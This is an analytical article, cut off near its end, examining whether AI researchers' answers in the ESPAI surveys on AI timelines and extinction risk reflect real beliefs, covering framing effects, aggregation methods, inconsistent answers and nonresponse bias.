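# Do AI researchers' survey answers on extinction risk and timelines express beliefs or noise?

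## The surveys, the best-known statistic and three ways to read the answers

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do everything human workers do, whether that would be good or bad for humanity, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs the survey, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has led all four rounds. Journalists, academics and campaigners often quote the results as the view of the field.

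People disagree about what the answers are worth. There is no established method for estimating extinction risk or timelines, and the answers change with the wording of the question. Some critics therefore regard the numbers as guesses with little basis, collected from the minority of researchers who chose to reply. Grace and her colleagues accept that the numbers are rough but hold that they show what AI researchers think. Others go further and cite the numbers as the odds that these events will happen.

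### The respondents and the questions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, which ran in 2016. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 editions of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, or 21%. For the second wave, AI Impacts returned to the same two conferences but contacted only a random half of the authors, because another survey team had the other half. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that 738 of about 4,271 people replied, or 17%. For the much larger 2023 wave, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the team added three more conferences and a journal and wrote to every author whose address they could find. They received at least one answer from 2,778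 of 18,459 working addresses, or 15%.

Grace ran a fourth wave in 2024, but no results from it seem to have appeared. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025, still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, also takes its latest ESPAI figures from 2023. The newest available answers therefore date from October 2023.

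AI Impacts keeps its invitations vague to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. The 2023 emails gave the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, but they included the organisers' names and links to earlier waves, from which recipients could have worked out that the survey covered it. The team also tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity.

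Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect backers from effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI catastrophe, of influencing how the questions were framed. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for such work is easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

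Each respondent gets a random selection of questions to keep the survey to about 15 minutes, so most questions have far fewer answers than the survey has respondents. Random assignment also lets the team test different wordings on comparable groups. For every question about timing, half the respondents see a number of years and give the probability that the milestone arrives by then (the fixed-years framing). The other half see a probability of 10%, 50% or 90% and give the number of years until the milestone is that likely (the fixed-probabilities framing). Both framings should produce the same forecast. If they don't, the difference is a framing effect, a change in answers caused only by the wording.

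Two milestones represent machines overtaking people altogether. One, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The 2016 team based its definition on a less demanding one from an earlier survey, which required only that a machine match a typical human in most professions.

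The other milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), is defined by occupations instead of the tasks used for HLMI. It is reached when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again better than people and at lower cost. Before this question, respondents estimate when four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will become fully automatable, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last.

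Nearly every respondent gets one general question about risk. They suppose that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent then gets one of three questions about extinction. The basic version asks how likely it is that "future AI advances" will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the basic version.

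AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives these main results. The team calculated the dates by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaging the curves.

| Question (2023 wave) | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 1,714 | 50% chance by 2047 |
| FAOL | 774 | 50% chance by 2116 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, basic version | 1,321 | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
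| The same, through loss of control | 661 | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

### Where "half say 10%" comes from

The best-known number from the survey predates this table. In the spring of 2023, a claim spread that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, made it central to their talk "The A.I. Dilemma" that March. They repeated it the same month in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which compared humanity's situation to boarding a plane after half its engineers had warned of a 10% chance of a crash. AI Impacts lists the essay among notable citations of the survey's 2022 wave, along with pieces in The Economist, Vox and Bloomberg.

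The claim could have come from either of two 2022 results. The likelier source is the loss-of-control question, since the talk referred to extinction through our inability to control AI. The median answer to that question was 10%, so at least half of the people who answered it (162, according to Grace and colleagues) gave 10% or more. The other possible source is the general question about long-run outcomes, where 48% of 559 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The basic extinction question does not fit, because its median answer, from 149 people, was 5%, even though it covers other routes to extinction as well as loss of control.

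Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that spring that the slogan turned the answers of a small group into the opinion of a whole field. Half of 162 is only 81 people, but the software chose those 162 at random from the respondents, so the share among all respondents should be within about eight percentage points of the share observed. The respondents may not represent researchers in general, though, because five in six of the people contacted in 2022 did not reply, and random assignment cannot correct for that.

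Grace responds to this kind of complaint in the FAQ by saying that nearly everyone answered some version of the extinction question. In 2023, 97% of respondents answered one of the two types of question that mention extinction, and 95% answered the other. The hundred-year version got 655 answers, but most of the thousands of people who didn't answer it never saw it. Respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.

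That settles the matter for 2023 but not quite for 2022, the wave the slogan came from. In 2022, 559 of 738 respondents (about three quarters) answered the general question, but only 311 (about two fifths) answered either extinction question. More than a quarter of that year's respondents did not finish the survey. The larger 2023 wave partly supports the slogan, since 51% gave at least 10% on the loss-of-control question but only 38% did so for "extremely bad" outcomes. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) quotes the full range of 38% to 51%, which is the more careful way to cite the result. Even then, "wipe out" is too strong, because the extinction questions also cover permanent disempowerment, and nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two.

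The 2023 wave also produced a widely repeated statistic. Scientific American described a run of headlines in January 2024 reporting that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median, meaning half the respondents gave 5% or more, and answers varied widely. The headlines made it sound as if researchers agreed on the number.

Something similar happens to the timelines. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The count is tiny, and Adamczewski calls the investigation brief, but it suggests that the 2047 forecast for HLMI is repeated much more often than the 2116 forecast for FAOL, which concerns nearly the same event.

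### Noise, opinion or forecast

On the noise reading, the answers reflect no stable belief. Researchers quickly give a number for a question they had never considered, and a slightly different question would have produced a different number. The survey's strongest critics come close to this view. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified. Neither man quite claims that respondents believe nothing. The strict version of the noise reading comes from Adamczewski, who does not oppose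 the survey and whose code AI Impacts plans to use. He writes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", given how far the answers move between framings.

Grace and her co-authors hold the opinion reading, that the answers report roughly what researchers think and are not measurements of the future. In the FAQ, Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She and her colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. On this view, rough opinions can still be informative. The survey is evidence against the reassuring claim people used to make that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the right figure is 5% or 10%, or whether the respondents are any good at prediction. Grace also argues that every policy on AI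 is a bet on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. This second argument, unlike the first, works only if the researchers' guesses have some connection with what will happen.

The forecast reading assumes that connection. VentureBeat headlined its coverage of the 2023 wave with a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within 20 years (the aggregate was 24). The plane comparison in the New York Times essay also relies on this reading. An engineer's warning is a reason to stay on the ground because engineers know about planes, and the comparison assumes that AI researchers know about AI catastrophe in the same way. Grace and colleagues made a more careful case for the forecast reading in 2017, with the first wave. They conceded that political experts had done worse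 than crude extrapolation in a long-running study, and that scientific breakthroughs look harder to predict than politics. But they saw grounds for optimism because progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over the long run, and an average of many people's predictions usually beats that of one person picked at random.

Whether an answer expresses a belief is a separate question from whether that belief is accurate, though the dispute often conflates them. A researcher can be sincerely and steadily convinced that HLMI is 30 years away and be wrong. Shaky individual answers can also average out to something useful, provided that each contains a little information and the errors point in different directions. If the errors all lean the same way, a larger sample only gives a more precise wrong number. Dietterich's remark about careful analysis is therefore a reason to doubt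 the answers' accuracy, but hardly a reason to doubt that they are beliefs, since people believe many things they have never analysed. Grace's figures on how many people answered show whose opinions the survey collected, not whether those opinions are right. One can test whether the answers are beliefs by changing a question's wording but not its meaning and checking whether they hold steady. Testing their accuracy requires evidence from outside the survey, above all from predictions whose dates have passed.

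## Whether the timeline answers hold together

The survey already contains such a test for the timelines, because the two framings put the same question to two random groups of researchers. The groups gave different answers. Adamczewski tabulates the raw 2023 responses for HLMI, before any curve fitting:

| Median answers for HLMI | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked for years | 10% chance in 5 years | 50% chance in 20 years | 90% chance in 50 years |
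| People asked for probabilities | 10% chance in 10 years | 30% chance in 20 years | 50% chance in 40 years |

The two groups can be compared directly at 20 years, where the people asked for years gave 50% and the people asked for probabilities gave 30%. When Grace and colleagues fit curves to the answers and average them, the 50% date is 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, is a blend of the two.

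Each group had more than 800 people, so chance can't explain a gap this size. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a separate 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. They describe the fixed-probabilities timelines as 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale and corresponds to about 43%. They also warn that none of the results in that analysis would remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

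The effect also appears for events less remote than HLMI. When people were asked how likely it was that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's whole job by 2043, their median answer was 50%. Among people asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future research. One possibility is that many researchers believe something vague, like "a few decades", and give a round number when they have to be specific. Every median in the table is round. The belief would then be real but coarse, and the numbers in the question could easily shift the answer. But they could shift a pure guess in the same way, so this effect doesn't show whether the answers are opinion or noise. It does limit the precision of any opinion the survey picks up. The 2047 estimate could fall anywhere from 2040 to 2057 because of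 this one choice of wording.

### Every task or every job

Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes a much bigger difference. The 2023 date for FAOL, 2116, is 69 years later than the date for HLMI. The two should be close together, since machines that can do every task could presumably do every job. The gap has exceeded 60 years in all three published waves, and it also appears in the raw answers under both framings. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20 for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. People asked for the chance within 20 years gave 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

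Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or a collapse to halt research might therefore give a later date for FAOL. This can't explain much of the gap. Suppose a typical respondent gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years if nothing disrupts science. To give FAOL only 2%, the same person would have to think there was a more than 90% chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent it in those 20 years. The calculation is rough because the medians come from separate groups, but few AI researchers can think such a disruption is that likely.

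The two groups have also just been thinking about different things. By the time respondents reach the FAOL question, they have dated the four specific jobs and the one they expect to be among the last to go. To be consistent, they can't date full automation earlier than the latest of those dates. The HLMI group isn't prompted to think of jobs that are hard to automate. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts, but the comparison behind that remark changes the question's wording as well as the order of the questions. Everyone who got the FAOL question in 2023 had seen the job questions first, so the data can't separate the two causes. Asking some people the FAOL question without the job questions would separate them.

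A third explanation is that respondents read "every task" more narrowly than the definition intends. They may picture typical, self-contained tasks when asked about tasks, but everything a person has to handle when asked about a job. Other dates in the 2023 survey support this. The aggregate forecasts put HLMI before machines can fully do the work of a surgeon or an AI researcher, and even before they can solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, which is a single task. If HLMI covers every task, none of these can come after it. Respondents seem to give later dates whenever they consider something specific and difficult, so the HLMI date may be earlier than they believe.

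The jobs that the researchers expected to be automated last support the same conclusion. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. AI researchers evidently find it easiest to think of obstacles in work like their own.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then extrapolated at a constant rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This is some support for the earlier date, though human-level performance in one research area is much easier to reach than HLMI.

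The 69-year gap is the best evidence in the timeline data that the answers are noise. But if the third explanation is right, respondents understood the two questions differently and had an opinion about each.

### From three answers to one date

Newspapers quote a single date that the survey team calculates in two stages, rather than asking respondents for it directly. Adamczewski's reanalysis shows which choices in that calculation affect the date.

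Each respondent supplies three points, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth rising curve to these points so that they can estimate the person's probability for any year. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. Software picks the pair that minimises the squared differences between the curve and the stated probabilities. In the example, the curve passes within about one percentage point of all three answers. But two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three points, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve puts it at 99.98%.

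In the second stage, the team calculates the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year, which produces the aggregate curve. The headline date is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Averaging the years themselves wouldn't work, because some people answer "never", which the team records as 100 million years. The mean of the answers for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski estimated that the original gamma curves fitted more than 15% of the responses extremely poorly. When he replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the aggregate hardly changed.

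The method of averaging matters far more. A mean of probabilities is barely affected by how extreme the extreme answers are, as Adamczewski shows with two imaginary forecasters. If one says 1% and the other 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%. An alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. It gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the forecaster who says 0.1% is well informed or merely overconfident.

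The geometric mean fails on the ESPAI data because many of the curves reach 0% or 100%, and such values force the whole result to 0% or 100%. Adamczewski avoided this by capping the extremes. He found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every probability below 10% were 10% and every one above 90% were 90%, which he thinks discards a lot of information.

For his own headline result he uses the median probability for each year. He also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, since he regards them as two wordings of one question. His figures differ considerably from those he gets with the original method:

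| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated 50% date for FAOL is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The median curve climbs more steeply than the mean because it ignores how far the minorities at either end are from everyone else. A few people who expect machines to take over soon pull the mean up in the early years, and those who think it will take centuries hold it down later. A reasonable analyst could therefore use the median and get 2073 from the same survey that gives 2047 with the mean, a difference of 26 years. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, so the later date is hardly a correction of the earlier one.

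One objection to pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is that an average of two contradictory answers describes nobody's view. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also contradict each other. He is right in principle, but those answers differ by 17 years, while the HLMI and FAOL answers differ by 69. Where there is room, giving both dates tells the reader more than giving one in between.

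Any single date also hides how much respondents disagree. On Adamczewski's pooled figures, a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 100%. The narrow band around the curve in the published charts shows how precisely the team knows the average, but readers could mistake it for agreement among respondents. A band wide enough to include 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. On FAOL, one large cluster of respondents is near 0% for 2080 and 2100, and another is near 100%. The FAOL date falls between these clusters, and few people in either would give it as their own estimate.

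### Answers that contradict themselves

Some answers can't express a belief about timing. The chance of reaching a milestone within 20 years can't be lower than the chance of reaching it within 10, but in 2023, 206 people gave at least one answer in which the probability fell over time. That was 7% of those who answered any timing question, compared with 5% in 2022. Grace and colleagues removed 555 such answers, about 3% of the 17,793 total.

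Some of these mistakes probably came from misreading the question rather than from carelessness. The team removed another 117 answers from people who had made this mistake elsewhere and whose three probabilities added up to exactly 100, as if they had been asked to divide 100% among the three periods. The filter would miss somebody who typed 10, 50 and 90 without thinking, so at least 3% of answers were careless or confused. Few respondents had a worked-out view before the survey. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive.

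### Movement between waves

If the answers express beliefs, they should stay steady while little changes and move when something relevant happens. The three published waves gave these dates:

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI dates behave roughly as beliefs should. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, whereas it would have slipped by six years if researchers had simply given the same number of years each time. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT. Even the framing that tends to produce later dates gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both framings combined in 2022. The raw answers also moved, so the curve fitting didn't create the shift. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median date for a 50% chance was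 2057 in the first wave, according to AI Impacts, and 20 years from the survey, or 2043, in 2023.

The pattern of the changes is stronger evidence of real beliefs than their size. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers for 32 tasks in the fixed-probabilities framing. Seven showed a statistically significant shift, all towards earlier dates, while chance alone would produce one or two. Five of the seven involve language: transcribing speech, translating speech, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and writing a bestseller. The dates for folding laundry, assembling LEGO and playing Angry Birds hardly changed. Among the jobs, the date for AI researcher moved about 22 years earlier and the date for truck driver didn't change. People who had watched language models improve for a year would revise their views this way, and meaningless answers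 would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

The four venues added in 2023 don't explain the shift, since respondents from the new and old venues differed by about three months on HLMI and six years on FAOL. This agreement is weak evidence that the answers are beliefs, because two large groups of people guessing in the same way would also agree on average. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also expected it earlier than those with degrees from North America in 2016 and 2022, and Zhang and colleagues found the same difference in 2019. This recurring difference is better evidence of belief, because random answers wouldn't keep varying with where people had studied.

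The FAOL dates are much less steady. They moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, although nothing between 2016 and 2022 gave researchers an obvious reason to become more pessimistic. Small samples partly explain the swings, with 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The split between the two camps probably makes the swings larger. In Adamczewski's version of the 2023 curve, the average takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50% and more than 700 years to rise from 50% to 80%. On a curve that flat, a change of a few percentage points can move the 50% date by decades. The swings may therefore reflect small changes in opinion, which is a good reason not to quote the FAOL date to the year.

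The individual tasks are harder to reconcile with steady beliefs. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 and only three had earlier ones, yet the date for HLMI, which includes all of them, was 14 years earlier. Some of this is an artefact, because respondents can only give dates in the future. The 2016 group expected machines to beat the best human players at Angry Birds by about 2020, so the 2023 date had to be later regardless of what respondents believed. That can't fully explain the later dates for tasks that the 2016 group placed decades away. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that 13 of the same 18 tasks had earlier dates in 2019 than in 2016. They used a different method of averaging, and AI Impacts warns that they reworded so many questions that much of their data isn't directly comparable.

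All these comparisons are between different groups of people. An average can stay the same even if everyone changes their answer at random, so the best test of whether the answers are noise is to ask the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey, using the original definition of HLMI. They could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The year by which the group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant.

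The group's average is also less useful than knowing whether the people who gave early dates the first time did so again. If they did, each person has at least a rough view. But the survey is mostly recording whatever came to mind that day if a person's first answer doesn't help predict the second. A three-year gap makes the result harder to interpret, because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Asking again after a few weeks would avoid that problem. The second round could also switch the framing, or give the HLMI group the FAOL question, to test whether individuals' answers are as inconsistent as the group averages.

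## Whether the extinction numbers report what researchers think

The three wordings of the extinction question allow the same kind of check. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more on the basic version, 51% on the loss-of-control version, and 41% on the version limited to the next 100 years. These figures are much closer together than the dates for HLMI and FAOL, but they aren't entirely consistent, because the loss-of-control version is narrower than the basic one and still got a higher figure.

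### Differences between the wordings

Respondents whose question had a 100-year limit gave lower answers, which makes sense because a time limit can only lower the risk. Chance would rarely produce a gap of six percentage points between groups of this size, so at least some respondents noticed the limit and allowed for it.

The loss-of-control result is harder to defend. Its median was 10%, against 5% for the basic version, which also covers other routes to extinction, such as somebody deliberately using AI to build a weapon. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through any of these routes combined. Each person saw only one version, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But two random groups from the same population should hold much the same opinions, and no coherent opinion fits both medians.

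AI Impacts, which had found the same medians in 2022, suggested two explanations. One was chance, and the groups that year were small. The other was the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge a specific, vivid story more likely than the broader category that contains it. Chance became less convincing when much larger groups gave the same medians in 2023.

The medians exaggerate the contradiction, though. If most people near the middle answer either 5% or 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group gives 10% or more. The share who answered 10% or more differed by four percentage points, 47% versus 51%. That was enough to double the median, but a difference that small could be luck.

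A comparison with the general question about long-run outcomes is more troubling, because the same people answered both. On average, they gave 9% to an "extremely bad" outcome but 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment on the basic extinction question. The share who gave 10% or more was 38% for the first and 47% for the second. So about 9% of them, at least, must have given 10% or more to extinction or disempowerment but less than 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome. For the general question, they were also told to assume that HLMI will exist, which ought to have raised their answers to it.

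The format may be responsible, since dividing 100% among five outcomes encourages people to put something on each, whereas they answer the extinction question with a single number. Some respondents may also regard permanent disempowerment as bad but not "extremely bad". Either way, the wording can change the answer by several percentage points.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that every version of the question has a median of at least 5%. She adds that if one group gives at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, and another gives at least 5% to extinction by a particular route, the whole population must give at least 5% to extinction by any route at any time. That inference assumes that people never rate a part as likelier than the whole, and the loss-of-control answers cast doubt on this assumption. But she hardly needs the inference, since the basic version alone had a median of 5%.

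### Careless answers

A few silly answers could also create the appearance of concern. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%*, discussed a poll in which 4% of Americans said shape-shifting reptilian people control the world. He doubted many of them believed it. Some had probably pressed the wrong button, some had gone along with the pollster, and others were annoyed or joking. In the same poll, 5% of Obama's voters said he was the Anti-Christ. Alexander wished pollsters would include an even more absurd question, such as whether Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtract the share who said yes.

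A similar group could badly distort the ESPAI means. Suppose 4% of respondents put 100% on an "extremely bad" outcome as a joke and the other 96% averaged 5.2%. The mean would be about 9% (0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 5.2%), which is the published figure, and the joke answers would account for almost half of it.

If 4% of respondents gave high answers as a joke, removing them would hardly change the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. Without the highest 4% of answers, that share would be 56%, and the share giving at least 10% would fall only from 38% to 35%. For the median to fall below 5%, high joke answers would have to make up about 16% of the sample. Joke answers from 4% of the sample also can't explain the mean of 16.2% on the basic extinction question. Even if they were all 100%, the mean without them would still be nearly 13%.

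Careless answers can also be too low. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the money or half the researchers, they got more answers of both 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood. On the extinction questions, a thoughtless 0% would partly cancel out a thoughtless 100%. Alexander limited his conclusion to very unpopular beliefs, where jokers may outnumber real believers, so it doesn't apply to a view that more than a third of respondents express.

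### What people mean by 5%

Sincere respondents can also give numbers that mean little. Commenting on Grace's forum post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Joshua Blake guessed that many respondents had entered 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". He regarded the published median as an upper limit on what AI researchers really think.

The results across waves give this some support:

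| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it 10% or more | no figure | 48% | 38% |
| Basic extinction question, median | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Loss-of-control question, median | not asked | 10% | 10% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell by about a third, and the share of respondents answering 10% or more dropped by ten percentage points, yet the median stayed at 5%. If 5% is a popular round answer, the median will stay there through quite large shifts in opinion and then suddenly jump. It was close to jumping in 2022, when it would have doubled to 10% if another 2% of respondents had answered 10% or more. Grace and colleagues treat the similar answers across surveys as robust evidence that most AI researchers see a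 real risk. The steady median is weaker evidence than it looks, because rounding would keep it steady even if opinions had shifted.

In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, on a question AI Impacts describes as "similar but non-identical" to its own. The ESPAI median was 5% both before and after, so the wording or the mix of people who replied seems a better explanation for the lower figure than a brief dip in concern.

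Some critics suspect an error much larger than rounding 3% to 5%. They think people unused to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. The evidence comes from a side experiment to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 project in which forecasters and experts estimated extinction risks. The organisers asked one group of college graduates for a percentage. They showed another group examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), before requesting an answer in the form "1 in X". The first group's median was a few percent, and the second's was less than one in ten million, about six orders of magnitude lower. Grace and colleagues describe the question as one about AI, while other accounts say it covered extinction from all causes, but the accounts agree on the rough size of the difference.

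The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Neither version is neutral, since asking for a percentage may lead people to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and mentioning lightning may lead them to think of very small probabilities.

In the FAQ, Grace replies that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She also argues that if 5% really meant less than 1%, the many answers of 10% or 50% would need explaining too. As far as she knows, the effect has turned up only once, and she adds that answers given as odds aren't necessarily more reliable.

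The first of these replies is strong. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 0%, so people who thought the risk negligible could say so and did. But this doesn't answer Blake, because someone with only a vague sense that the risk is small but real could sincerely write 2%, 5% or 8%.

Grace also argues that if thinking about unlikely events made people lower their estimates, those who had thought most about AI's impacts would give the lowest numbers, and they don't. This argument is less convincing, because worry about AI may have led them to think about it.

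The effect may be smaller among AI researchers, because they work with probabilities. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, wrote in a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee had expected it to be weaker among the tournament's experts, because most of them already had considered views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. Only the second reason clearly applies to ESPAI, since many of its respondents had no considered view. None of the published ESPAI waves asked for odds. Giving an odds version to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents would show how much the format matters for AI researchers.

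### Who replied

Even if every answer is sincere, the respondents may not think like the 85% of people contacted who didn't respond. A commenter under Grace's post noted that some leading medical journals want survey response rates above 60%. Grace and colleagues answer that 15% is ordinary for this type of survey. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. But a survey with an ordinary response rate can still have nonresponse bias. Larger payments don't necessarily raise the rate. Although $50 worked in 2023, Grace says that when she tried $100 the year before, "if anything it lowered the response rate".

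Grace kept the invitation vague, and in 2022 she also sent it under different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI extinction. She saw no systematic difference in response, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

People could still leave once they saw the questions, but in 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. Her calculation leaves out another 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome below 5%, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, just enough to push the median below 5%. That assumption is extreme, because they could see only the first three pages without answering,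 and extinction didn't come up until the third.

The 2022 results are less reliable because only 73% of respondents finished the survey. If everyone who didn't reach or answer the general question would have given less than 10%, the share giving 10% or more would have been 36% instead of 48%. That is close to the 2023 figure of 38%, so dropouts could explain some of the apparent fall in concern between the two waves.

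For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also underrepresented, as were people in Asia, to a lesser extent. These imbalances don't seem to have inflated the extinction numbers. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. It was 10% among people with a first degree from Asia, so a more representative sample might have given slightly higher answers.

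Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation and told Scientific American that busy, senior people were probably less likely to reply. Among those who did reply, seniority had a mixed effect on the answers. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, about the same as everyone else, but the share was 48% among those with 20 or more years in their field.

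Even if respondents and non-respondents have similar jobs and citation counts, their opinions may differ. Among researchers with similar jobs and citation counts, those worried about extinction may have been more willing to answer. Some sceptics declined because of the questions themselves, as Thomas Dietterich did after reading them.

In a comment on Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated how such a bias would affect the results. Roughly 40% of respondents gave 10% or more, and he supposed that people this worried had been three times as likely to reply as everyone else. If *s* is the worried share of respondents and *r* is how many times as likely they were to reply, the worried share of the whole population is *s*/(*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). With *s* = 0.4 and *r* = 3, this is 18%, which Christiano gives as 20%.

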